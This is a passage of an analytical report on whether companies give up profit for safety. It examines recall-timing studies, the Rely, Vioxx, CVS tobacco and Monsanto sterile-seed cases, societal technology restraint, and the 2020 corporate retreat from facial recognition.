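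### Whether investors punish firms for acting early

The most direct evidence on timing comes from *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009), which found that investors reacted more negatively to early recalls than to late ones. The study examined 153 recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007. It counted a recall as early if the firm announced it before consumers had reported any incident and before the Consumer Product Safety Commission required it. By that definition, 38 recalls were early and 115 were late.

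Two later studies used similar definitions and got results in the other direction.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Bernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | US consumer products, 1996–2007 | Listed Chinese companies, 2002–2011 | Companies worldwide, 2005–2014 |
| Early / late | 38 / 115 | 19 / 23 | 98 / 136 |
| Share early | 25% | 45% | 42% |
| Abnormal return, early | −0.60% | −0.45 standard deviations | −1.1% |
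| Abnormal return, late | +0.38% | −1.10 standard deviations | −2.5% |

The returns in the first column come from Zhao and colleagues' review of earlier work and cover a smaller set of 24 early and 65 late recalls. The gain after late recalls was too small to distinguish from zero. The table leaves out another 62 recalls that Bernon and colleagues could not classify.

Chen and colleagues explain their result through signalling, the idea that people who lack information draw conclusions from what better-informed people do. The firm's managers know how bad the defect is and investors don't. When a company recalls a product that has not yet hurt anyone, investors may reason that its managers would have waited unless they had found something terrible. On this account, investors are reacting to large losses they expect, perhaps wrongly, rather than punishing the firm for acting responsibly.

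The same theory can also predict the opposite. Zhao and colleagues argue that a firm with a minor, cheap defect will readily admit it, while a firm with a ruinous one stays silent until a regulator forces it to act. Investors should then treat an early recall as good news, so the theory alone can't be used to predict how they will react.

Perhaps the early recalls involved more serious hazards. The gap in Chen and colleagues' results is about one percentage point, and by Bernon and colleagues' figures a deadly hazard costs six points more than a rule violation. Deadly hazards would therefore need to be only about 16 percentage points more common among early recalls than late ones to produce the whole gap. Chen and colleagues report that their result held regardless of the characteristics of the firm and the product, but investors' fears about a defect are hard to capture in a dataset.

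Serious defects seem to come to light later than minor ones, which is a problem for this explanation. Researchers at the University of South Carolina found that recall delays grow with the severity of the defect. One of them, Satish Jayachandran, suggests that nobody wants to admit to a serious fault, and that engineers need longer to work out what went wrong.

I find surprise a likelier explanation.

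By the time a firm announces a late recall, newspapers may have reported injuries for months and investors may already have sold their shares. An early recall is often the first investors hear of the problem. If a defect costs shareholders 1% of the company's value either way, the share price will fall 1% on the day of an early recall and perhaps 0.3% on the day of a late one.

The two studies with the opposite result have problems too. In the Chinese sample, the late-recalling industries were all outside carmaking, and the counts imply that 19 of the 20 car recalls were early. So comparing early with late recalls is almost the same as comparing cars with food, drugs and electronics, and Chinese investors may punish a food scandal more for reasons unrelated to timing. In the worldwide sample, returns varied so much that the difference between −1.1% and −2.5% could easily be chance. Older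 American studies also disagree. According to Zhao and colleagues, Davidson and Worrell (1992) found bigger losses after government-ordered recalls than after voluntary ones, while Rupp (2001) found no such difference.

In all three samples, most of the recalls that researchers could classify came only after someone had complained, been hurt or called in a regulator.

### The long run

Customers may later reward an early recall even if investors dislike it on the day it is announced, but this is hard to measure. Yun (2014), in *Essays on Product Recalls, New Product Preannouncements, and Shareholder Value*, notes that Ford lost 27.9% of its market value in the year after it announced a recall of 13 million vehicles in 2000. Share prices were falling generally at the time, though, and many other events affect a carmaker's value over a year. Large carmakers also announce recalls so often that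 the years following them overlap.

Yun handles the overlap with a calendar-time portfolio, a hypothetical portfolio that each month holds shares in every company that recently announced a recall. Yun compares the portfolio's return with the return expected for shares of similar risk, so a company with several recent recalls doesn't count as several independent pieces of evidence.

Yun studied 185 car recalls from 1997 to 2002. Firms that started a recall voluntarily did worse in the days around the announcement but better in the long run. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) did a similar analysis of 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015. According to a summary by Texas A&M University (2017), larger recalls did lasting damage to a firm's value, but the damage was smaller if the firm had started the recall itself and if it worked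 hard to fix the cars afterwards. In the short term, these effects were again reversed.

This finding is the best evidence that acting first pays. It appeared in two separate periods, although the same researchers did both studies. It also helps reconcile the conflicting results above, since Chen and colleagues measured only the first reaction. The Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* concludes from it that firms should "do the right thing" in a crisis.

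That advice goes a little beyond the evidence. Companies that volunteer recalls may have better managers, who would have produced better returns anyway. "Voluntary" also has a weaker meaning here than "early" did for Chen and colleagues. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) explain in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* that a car recall counts as voluntary if the regulator had not yet opened an investigation, and people may already have died by then. The firms that acted first also still lost value from large recalls, though less than other firms did.

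A chief executive who acts early may also be replaced by the board before the firm sees the full benefit, because the short-term loss comes within days and the benefit builds up over a longer period.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Carmakers can also time their recalls around their competitors' recalls. The University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes a study of 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013, of which 73% came in clusters. Typically, one company announced a recall after about 16 days without any, and seven or eight others followed over the next 34 days. The first company's stock-market penalty was up to 67% larger than those of the companies that followed, and it was larger when the gap before its recall was longer.

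Kaitlin Wowak and her co-authors conclude that firms hide in the herd, consciously or not, and that this keeps dangerous cars on the road for longer. Some of the clustering must have innocent causes. There were 3,117 recalls in 48 years, or one every five or six days on average, so many would have bunched together by chance, and carmakers that share a supplier may discover the same faulty part in the same month. The extra penalty for going first is harder to dismiss, and it gives a manager who has just learned of a defect a reason to delay the recall for a few weeks.

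Wowak suggests requiring firms to report the date they learned of a defect, which would cost little. The Food and Drug Administration already requires this, so it can see how long firms waited, but the car safety regulator did not when the study appeared.

*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) found a similar trade-off in car recalls from 2010 to 2015. Recalling after competitors helped a firm's performance, though each further delay helped less, and going first had advantages for sales. A long delay in telling owners that a repair was ready hurt the firm. The South Carolina researchers also found that the stock-market loss grew the longer a firm took to issue a recall. Together, these results suggest that recalling a few weeks after a rival can help a firm financially, but a long delay usually doesn't.

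### Managers who fear a lawsuit

Managers decide on recalls, and their interests differ from the company's. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit bears much of the cost of a recall and may leave before the benefit appears. But the fear that shareholders will sue gives managers a reason to recall early.

In a derivative lawsuit, shareholders sue directors or executives on the company's behalf for neglecting their duties. Any money recovered goes to the company. The Conversation's *Sue me if you can* gives the example of Boeing, whose current and former directors agreed to a $225 million settlement over their oversight of the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

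About half of American states have "universal demand" laws, which make such suits much harder to bring. Shareholders must first ask the board to sue the people responsible. The board often includes those same people, so it usually refuses, and judges tend to accept its decision. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, which has no such law.

*So, Sue Me...If You Can!* (2024) found that firms incorporated in states that had adopted the laws became almost 30% less likely to announce a recall. Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues summarise this study of theirs in *The Boeing Lesson*.

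The design is better than in most research on recalls. States adopted the laws at different times between 1989 and 2015, so the researchers could compare firms in states that had just changed the law with firms in states that had not. Suppose one state passes the law in 1995 and another in 2005. If recalls fall among each state's firms only after that state passes the law, a national trend can't explain the declines. Local economic conditions are also an unlikely explanation, because the law that applies is that of the state where a company is incorporated, which is often not where it makes or sells its products.

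Hoffmann and colleagues report that the result holds when they control for improvements in quality. This makes it less likely that companies in those states had less to recall because they began making safer products. The drop was also smaller at firms with a strong customer focus or close monitoring by large institutional investors, as we would expect if managers looking after themselves caused it.

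The 30% drop is relative, so a firm with a 10% chance of announcing a recall in a given year would go to about 7%. The study counts recalls, not injuries, and some of the missing recalls may have been unnecessary ones that nervous managers would have made to protect themselves. The laws had other effects, including more innovation, and newer products may have different defects. Firms incorporated in Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, were included only as a comparison group.

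The finding is important despite these caveats, because the laws did not change what the company owed its customers. Injured people could sue the firm as before, and its brand was worth just as much. In the inequality, q, D, B and G stayed roughly the same for the firm, but recalls still fell. A good part of what looks like a company's restraint seems to come from a few individuals' fear of personal consequences.

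### When self-interest is enough

A profit-seeking firm has the strongest reason to act early when harm would follow quickly, people would know which product caused it, and the firm has a valuable name to protect. Johnson & Johnson was in this position during the 1982 Tylenol poisonings. With its talc, any harm was slow and disputed, so a manager thinking about the next few years would have seen little chance of the firm being held responsible in that time, however large the eventual lawsuits.

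It also matters how far along the product is in its sales. *Before It's Too Late* models how a profit-maximising manufacturer times a recall and tests the predictions on car data. It finds that a firm will consider delaying when it notices the defect early, while most of the product's sales still lie ahead and a recall would protect the most people.

A company can still do too little about a dangerous product even when it must pay for every injury. Spier (2009), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, analyses a manufacturer that learns of a danger after selling the product and is strictly liable, so it must compensate injured customers even if it was not at fault. Once the risk is high enough, the manufacturer offers to buy the product back, but the price is too low, so too many people keep using it. A higher price would bring in more units, but the firm would have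 to pay it to everyone, including owners who would have accepted less. Spier finds that a legal duty to warn customers after the sale, with liability for firms that neglect it, would work better.

Self-interest also fails as a reason for caution when the possible harm is larger than the company's value, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a firm worth $10 billion would permanently give up $500 million by withholding a product, a disaster could cost its shareholders at most $10 billion, so withholding the product pays only if the chance of disaster is above 5%. That threshold is the same whether the disaster would cost the public $20 billion or $2 trillion. A frontier AI developer with the same finances that put the chance of a catastrophe from its next model at 2% could still serve its shareholders' financial interests by releasing it.

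## Have firms given up profitable products for good over safety?

Firms have given up profitable products for good over safety, but rarely products they depended on. Tylenol capsules were back on sale after about ten weeks, and most customers came back. A permanent exit is a harder test because the firm can't expect to recover the sales later. In 2004, the American drug company Merck permanently withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that brought in 11% of its revenue. By contrast, Rely tampons and the tobacco sold at CVS pharmacies each accounted for less than 2% of their sellers' revenue. Monsanto had never sold the sterile seeds it renounced in 1999.

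### Rely tampons, 1980

In May 1980 investigators told the CDC, the American public health agency, about 55 cases of toxic shock syndrome. This newly recognised and sometimes fatal illness causes a high fever, a rash like sunburn and problems in several organs. Almost all the patients were women, and most had fallen ill during their periods. By June three studies had linked the illness to tampons, according to CDC's *Reduced Incidence of Menstrual Toxic-Shock Syndrome*. Later studies found a much higher risk among users of Procter & Gamble's Rely brand. The company withdrew Rely in September, within days of that finding, Time's *Tampon Tussle* reported.

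Procter & Gamble withdrew its Rely tampons while they were selling well. By August, Rely had 20% of tampon sales, and the share of the market leader, Tampax, had fallen from 52% to 40%. *Procter and Gamble and Toxic Shock Syndrome*, a business-ethics case study, puts the cost of the withdrawal at $75 million after tax. That was a heavy loss for the tampon business, whose annual sales were under $108 million, but only 0.7% of the company's total sales of $10.8 billion.

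Procter & Gamble had little choice. The case study attributes the withdrawal partly to fear that the FDA would force a recall. A forced recall would have required the company to admit that Rely was unsafe, and injured women could have used that admission in court. Shops were also removing Rely on their own. A New England supermarket chain told Time that it had done so as soon as the reports of illness appeared. About 400 lawsuits still followed, according to Time's *A Verdict on Tampons*.

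The illness then became much rarer. The CDC received reports of 812 menstrual cases in 1980 and 45 in 1989. Thirty-eight women died in 1980, and none died in 1988 or 1989.

Rely's withdrawal probably explains a large part of the fall in cases. In one group of patients, 71% had used Rely. If that group was typical, a Rely user's risk was about ten times that of a woman using another brand, and cases would have fallen by nearly two thirds if every Rely user had switched brands. The withdrawal's effect may have been smaller, because publicity about Rely could have made doctors more likely to report illness among its users, and women who liked Rely may have switched to the most absorbent of the other brands.

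Changes across the industry also mattered a lot. More absorbent tampons carried a higher risk whatever the brand, so other manufacturers made their tampons less absorbent, and in 1982 the FDA required labels advising women to use the least absorbent tampon that met their needs. The share of tampon users who chose very absorbent products fell from 42% in 1980 to 1% in 1986. Without these changes, Rely's rivals would have kept causing some of the harm.

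Procter & Gamble never brought Rely back, but it eventually returned to the tampon business by buying Tampax. *Clinical Safety-in-Use Study of a New Tampon Design* (Shehin, Jones and colleagues, 2003) describes a safety trial of a new Tampax design run by the company's researchers.

### Vioxx, 2004

Merck had far more to lose with Vioxx, a painkiller with annual sales of $2.5 billion by 2003. The drug went on sale in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers.

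Merck was also running a three-year trial to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon that can turn cancerous. On 23 September 2004, the trial's outside monitoring board told the company that the drug might be damaging patients' hearts. According to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, 45 of the 1,287 patients taking Vioxx had suffered heart attacks (3.5%), compared with 25 of the 1,299 taking a placebo (1.9%). The difference between the groups appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The FDA described the events more broadly, as heart attacks, strokes and similar problems.

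Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide a week later. Its share price fell that day from $45.07 to $33.00, or 27%.

The FDA had not asked Merck to withdraw Vioxx. The agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), published on the day of the withdrawal, states that Merck decided "independent of input from FDA". Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, said he believed the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new warning on the label. Such a claim is easy to make after the fact, but this one has some support. In February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing Vioxx to be sold, according to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*.

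Returned pills, unsold stock and the cost of the withdrawal reduced Merck's 2004 profit by $553 million, or about 9%. The company also estimated that it lost $700 million to $750 million in sales in the last three months of the year. After that it was giving up as much as $2.5 billion a year.

Merck probably gave up less than that, since it could not have kept all those sales. It would have had to sell the painkiller with a warning that long-term use might double the risk of a heart attack, while Celebrex, a similar drug from a rival, carried no such warning. If three quarters of patients had switched, withdrawing the drug would have cost Merck about $625 million a year, or 3% of its revenue. Continuing to sell it would also have exposed Merck to lawsuits from anyone who had a heart attack after the trial. A cautious lawyer might have recommended withdrawal for purely financial reasons.

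The fall in the share price is an even worse measure of what the decision cost. It wiped out about $28 billion of Merck's market value, according to Fox News. That is more than ten years of Vioxx sales. The average loss for drug recalls in the event study by Bernon and colleagues was 4.6%. Investors must have been expecting enormous lawsuits and damage to Merck's reputation, and the trial result would have caused much of that whatever Merck decided.

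Merck's timing was much worse. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients taking Vioxx had fewer ulcers but more heart attacks (0.5% against 0.1%, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, note that the result was attributed to naproxen's protective effect, which was the more convenient explanation for Merck.

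In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck for playing down Vioxx's risk to the heart. Merck still spent $171 million promoting the drug to doctors in 2002, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*. The label did not mention the findings of the VIGOR trial until April 2002.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British medical records to test whether Merck could have been sure of Vioxx's cardiovascular risks earlier. The researchers took patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and checked whether each was more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. Comparing patients with themselves removes differences that don't change over time, such as sex or family history. This method found a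 clear link using only the first two years of data, up to May 2001, while a more conventional comparison with other patients needed three years.

These researchers knew what they were looking for, which made the risk easier to find. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, a review in an Australian medical journal, argues that there was no conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials before 2004. Merck had strong reasons for suspicion by 2001 but no proof until 2004, and it kept selling and advertising the drug in between.

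Merck may even have made money by waiting. It settled about 50,000 lawsuits for $4.85 billion in 2007, and in 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour over its marketing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation* (2011). The insurance news site ProgramBusiness put the total paid in settlements at nearly $6 billion, compared with over $11 billion in Vioxx sales. Those sales were not all profit, and Merck also had legal fees, so the drug may have lost money overall. But the settlements were not clearly large enough to wipe out the gain from selling it.

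Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx prevented harm. About two million people were taking the drug at the time. If all of them had continued for three years and faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, about 32,000 more would have had a heart attack or a similar event. Many would have stopped sooner, so the true number is probably lower.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a much larger figure for the harm already done, 1.3 million extra events worldwide. It applies the trial's risk to all 80 million people who ever took the drug. This is almost certainly too high, because most of them would have taken it for much less than three years.

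### Tobacco at CVS, 2014

On 3 September 2014 CVS, one of America's largest pharmacy chains, stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops. The company expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year, including sales of other items that smokers buy when they come in for cigarettes (Wright, 2014, *CVS removes tobacco products*). That was 1.6% of its 2013 revenue of roughly $127 billion.

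No national law or regulator required CVS to stop selling tobacco, although San Francisco and Boston had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies. CVS also had little reason to fear lawsuits from smokers, who had long been suing the manufacturers instead. It therefore faced less legal and regulatory pressure than Procter & Gamble or Merck did.

Dropping tobacco also suited the company's plans. CVS changed its name to CVS Health at about the same time, and much of its business was managing prescription-drug benefits for employers and insurers. Those customers pay for the treatment of smokers, so selling cigarettes made CVS an awkward partner for them. AJMC, a health care publication, reported in 2015 that CVS's earnings were rising because the benefits business had made up for the lost tobacco revenue. Nobody knows how much of that business CVS won by giving up tobacco. The decision may have cost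 the company much less than the $2 billion in lost sales suggests, or even nothing.

Walgreens, CVS's main rival, faced the same evidence about smoking and went on selling cigarettes. When shareholders challenged this at an annual meeting, the chairman, James Skinner, replied that Walgreens tried to persuade people to stop smoking but also respected customers' choices, according to an article reposted by Clear The Air, an anti-smoking group. This suggests that public pressure alone did not force CVS to stop selling cigarettes. It also fits the view that CVS had commercial reasons to stop, because Walgreens had no benefits business of similar size to protect.

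After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, its customers could still buy them at Walgreens and thousands of petrol stations. *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) examined whether they did. All the researchers worked for CVS at the time, and CVS paid for the study.

Polinski and colleagues first looked at households that record their shopping for a market research firm. Of the 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 31% then went at least six months without buying any, compared with 19% of households that had bought only from other shops. After adjusting for income, how much people had been buying and other differences, the CVS households were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes.

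This effect is plausible but limited to a small group. The CVS-only households were mostly light smokers, averaging 13 packs in three months, compared with 30 among people who shopped elsewhere. A larger group of 453 households had bought cigarettes both at CVS and at other shops, and they were no more likely to stop than people who had never bought them at CVS.

The second part of the study compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with three states where it had no shops. Over eight months, smokers in the 13 states each bought about five fewer packs than expected from the comparison, or 95 million fewer in total. Polinski and colleagues describe this as 1% of sales, but five packs would be 1% only if the average smoker bought about 500 packs in eight months, which is more than two a day.

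The estimate of 95 million fewer packs also looks too high. Even if the whole $2 billion had been spent on cigarettes at $6 a pack, CVS would have sold only about 220 million packs nationwide in eight months. More than 40% of those sales would have had to disappear rather than move to another shop. That is hard to believe, because most of its customers in the household data also bought cigarettes elsewhere and kept smoking. CVS probably reduced smoking slightly, but by less than its own study suggests.

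### Monsanto's sterile seeds, 1999

On 4 October 1999 Monsanto, a leading developer of genetically modified crops, pledged not to sell seeds engineered to grow into plants whose own seeds would be sterile. Critics called the technology "Terminator". With these seeds, farmers who normally save part of their harvest for planting would have had to buy new seed every year.

Monsanto was under intense pressure. *Terminator Terminated?* (1999), by ETC Group, a campaign group that opposed the technology, describes 18 months of worldwide protest. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that funds crop research, told Monsanto's board that the technology threatened subsistence farmers who were too poor to buy new seed. Graham's *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* attributes the reversal above all to Conway's rebuke. It adds that Monsanto's share price was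 suffering and that the controversy might have frightened off potential buyers of the company.

Monsanto gave up very little. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, Shapiro (1999) conceded that Monsanto did not yet own any sterile-seed technology. The US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, a seed company that Monsanto was trying to acquire, had patented the best-known version. Shapiro wrote that the technology was at least five years from any possible sale and might never work commercially. He also kept open the option of switching off only the engineered trait and leaving the seed fertile, so Monsanto could still hope to charge farmers for that trait each year.

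The pledge has lasted, despite early doubts. In 2003 campaigners quoted by GMWatch complained that a Monsanto employee had helped write a seed-industry paper supporting sterile seeds. But no company has brought them to market, not even Monsanto after it bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007.

This is only loosely a safety case, because the danger was to farmers' incomes rather than their health. It shows that a company can drop a product before launch, when no one has yet been harmed, but the company did not own this product, could not yet make it and might never have sold it.

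### Which losses were large and freely chosen

| | Rely | Vioxx | Tobacco at CVS | Sterile seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue given up, as a share of annual sales | Under 1% | Up to 11%, perhaps nearer 3% | 1.6% | None yet |
| Freedom of choice | Low | High, but lawsuits loomed | High | Fairly low |
| Timing | After dozens of deaths | Four years after the first strong warning | 50 years after the US government's first major report on smoking | Before launch |
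| Duration | Permanent for Rely, but the firm returned to tampons | Permanent | 12 years so far | 27 years so far |
| Effect on the danger | Large, with help from industry-wide changes | Large | Small | Prevented it, if the seeds would have worked |

Only Merck's loss was both large and, to a considerable degree, voluntary. But Merck acted only after a trial had given it proof, which it could not have hidden for long. CVS was the freest to choose, but it gave up a small part of its business and expected to gain elsewhere.

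None of the four companies gave up a large, established source of revenue before anyone was hurt. Less publicized cases may exist, but these four provide no evidence that a firm will abandon a bestselling product over a danger it can only predict.

### Technologies that whole societies turned down

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for stronger examples of restraint. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm other people. That is stricter than the usual idea of putting safety first. Vioxx would probably not qualify, because Merck itself faced huge lawsuits if it kept selling the drug.

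According to AI Impacts, researchers collect possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. They then pick a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. Like the famous recalls, cases chosen this way can't show how often restraint happens.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated and a larger number of candidates they have not, such as airships and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

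| Technology | Estimated value given up | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements, political decisions and accidents |
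| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but not for delay |

Each range spans a factor of ten but may still be too narrow. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) puts the cost of resisting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, which is above the range in the table.

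Korzekwa concludes that social norms can be a powerful deterrent, especially when enforceable rules back them up. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants being built, the industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so the technology stayed uncompetitive. Korzekwa also suggests that if Pfizer had defied the FDA and medical ethics by infecting volunteers with COVID-19 in a vaccine trial, it would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence, which would have been far worse than a fine.

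Norms alone accounted for more of the restraint in geoengineering, where scientists treated even research on the subject as taboo. But the taboo depended on a small community and proved fragile. After one prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within about two years.

The finding about norms and rules only partly applies to single firms, because it explains how a society can stop firms from doing something profitable rather than how a firm stops itself. Companies are among the main actors in only one of the three cases, the vaccine trials, where ethics boards could block them. Korzekwa thinks those boards work because their members take the blame if a trial goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. Chief executives usually have the opposite incentives.

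The temptation to proceed was also different in these cases, because no single company could have captured all of the value. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, an AI developer that holds back will bear more of the loss than most of the actors in these cases did.

The four corporate cases fit the finding in one respect. Disapproval of smoking was strong in 2014, but no national rule stopped pharmacies from selling cigarettes. CVS quit selling them, Walgreens continued, and most smokers kept buying. After Rely was withdrawn, the FDA's labelling rule covered every tampon manufacturer, so women could not avoid the warning by switching brands.

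## What did IBM, Amazon and Microsoft give up over facial recognition?

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up almost no revenue when they cut back sales of facial recognition software in June 2020. Amazon's best-known police customer was paying it about $7 a month, and Microsoft had no American police customers. In their favor, the companies acted before anyone had publicly tied a wrongful arrest to their own software, and Amazon and Microsoft have kept their promises, read narrowly, for more than six years. But police had other suppliers, and the available figures suggest that they run facial recognition searches far more often now than in 2020.

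### What the software does and why people objected

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and looks for similar strings in a database. Police use it to identify people in security camera footage or social media posts. The Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post report from 2019, described its use by the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the first American police force known to have adopted Amazon's version, Rekognition. Deputies could search more than 300,000 mugshots and ran over 1,000 searches in a year. Amazon advised police to rely only on matches in which the system was 99% confident, but the sheriff's office had removed the confidence scores from the screen, and deputies saw five possible matches for every search, even when the matches were weak.

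A wrong match can send police after an innocent person, and research suggested that the risk was unequal. In 2018, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that IBM's software got the gender wrong for almost 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men, as Consumer Reports noted. Classifying gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, but a federal study in December 2019 supported the finding of bias, according to Crockford and Takei of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigned against police use of the technology.

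In July 2018 the ACLU ran its own test, using Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* notes that the 28 were disproportionately people of colour. Amazon argued that false matches do not make the technology flawed and that users need to set a suitable confidence threshold. That is a reasonable reply to the ACLU's test, but it does little to defend how Washington County was using the product.

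Many campaigners would have objected even to software that made no mistakes, because it would be better at tracking people at a protest. Some of them wanted a ban for that reason.

### What each company promised

Google acted first, announcing in December 2018 that its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. It had no such service on sale at the time.

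The other three decisions came within four days, two weeks after a white police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and set off protests across the United States. On 8 June 2020 IBM (2020) told members of Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. The next day Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised not to sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

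| | What the company ruled out | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | A general-purpose service, for the time being | Specialised uses |
| IBM, 2020 | Marketing, selling or updating general-purpose software | Support for existing clients, custom systems, face scans that unlock devices |
| Amazon, 2020 | Police use of Rekognition for a year | Private customers, charities that look for missing children, perhaps federal agencies |
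| Microsoft, 2020 | Sales to US police departments until a national law exists | Foreign police, prisons, perhaps federal agencies |

The most important gap in the companies' promises concerned federal agencies. Microsoft had pitched facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018, according to emails that the ACLU obtained. The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* (2020), published a week after the promises, reported that neither Microsoft nor Amazon had confirmed whether its promise covered agencies such as the FBI.

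Amazon then narrowed its promise. The original announcement referred simply to police use, but by 26 June, Amazon's terms of service limited the moratorium to police departments using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced the change through archived copies of the terms.

None of the companies promised to stop supplying police with other technology. In its letter, IBM encouraged the use of body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques" in policing. The company had been developing crime-prediction tools since the 1990s, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*.

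### How little money was at stake

Washington County paid Amazon about $700 to load its first big batch of photographs and about $7 a month after that. The police in Orlando, Florida, had also tried Rekognition, but their contract had expired by June 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported.

The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. If all of them had signed up on Washington County's terms, Amazon would have collected a one-time $12.6 million and $1.5 million a year after that. Amazon's sales in 2020 were $386 billion, or about $1.5 million every two minutes.

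Big cities would have run more searches and paid more. The revenue of Clearview AI, a start-up that sells face searches to police, is a better guide to what the market might be worth. Clearview had $16 million in annual recurring revenue in early 2025 and was not yet profitable, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Business of that size would have added 0.004% to Amazon's sales in 2020. CVS gave up about 400 times as large a share of its sales when it dropped tobacco.

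Microsoft gave up only future sales. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that it was not selling facial recognition to American police at the time. In 2019, he had said that the company turned down a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over.

IBM did give up a product, though a minor one. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that the business did not generate significant revenue, and a Morningstar analyst quoted in The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020) expected little financial effect. IBM seems to have already planned to drop the product, since Computer Weekly pointed out that the company had removed facial recognition from its public programming interface in September 2019, nine months before its letter to Congress. Stephanie Hare, an independent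 researcher, observed that technology companies drop unprofitable products all the time but don't usually write to Congress about it.

These figures leave out side effects. A police force that resented the decision might have moved its other cloud business elsewhere. Some employees and customers, on the other hand, would have been pleased. Either effect could easily have outweighed the lost sales.

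### Why they acted in June 2020

The evidence about errors was not new. The ACLU and dozens of other groups had asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments in May 2018, and later made the same demand of Microsoft, but both companies refused. Some of Amazon's employees and investors joined the campaign, and shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, but the proposals failed. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud division, had defended police use of Rekognition that February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

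Between February and June the politics changed much more than the evidence. The protests made it embarrassing to supply surveillance technology to the police, and probably explain most of Amazon's reversal. They explain less of IBM's decision. A company representative told Axios that IBM had made the decision over a period of months and had already informed customers (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Floyd's murder probably affected when and how IBM announced its exit more than whether it left.

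Lawmakers were also moving to restrict facial recognition. On the day of IBM's letter, Democrats in Congress introduced a policing bill that would have limited federal use of the technology and banned its use with police body cameras (Michigan Public, 2020). San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already banned government use, and Boston was about to do the same.

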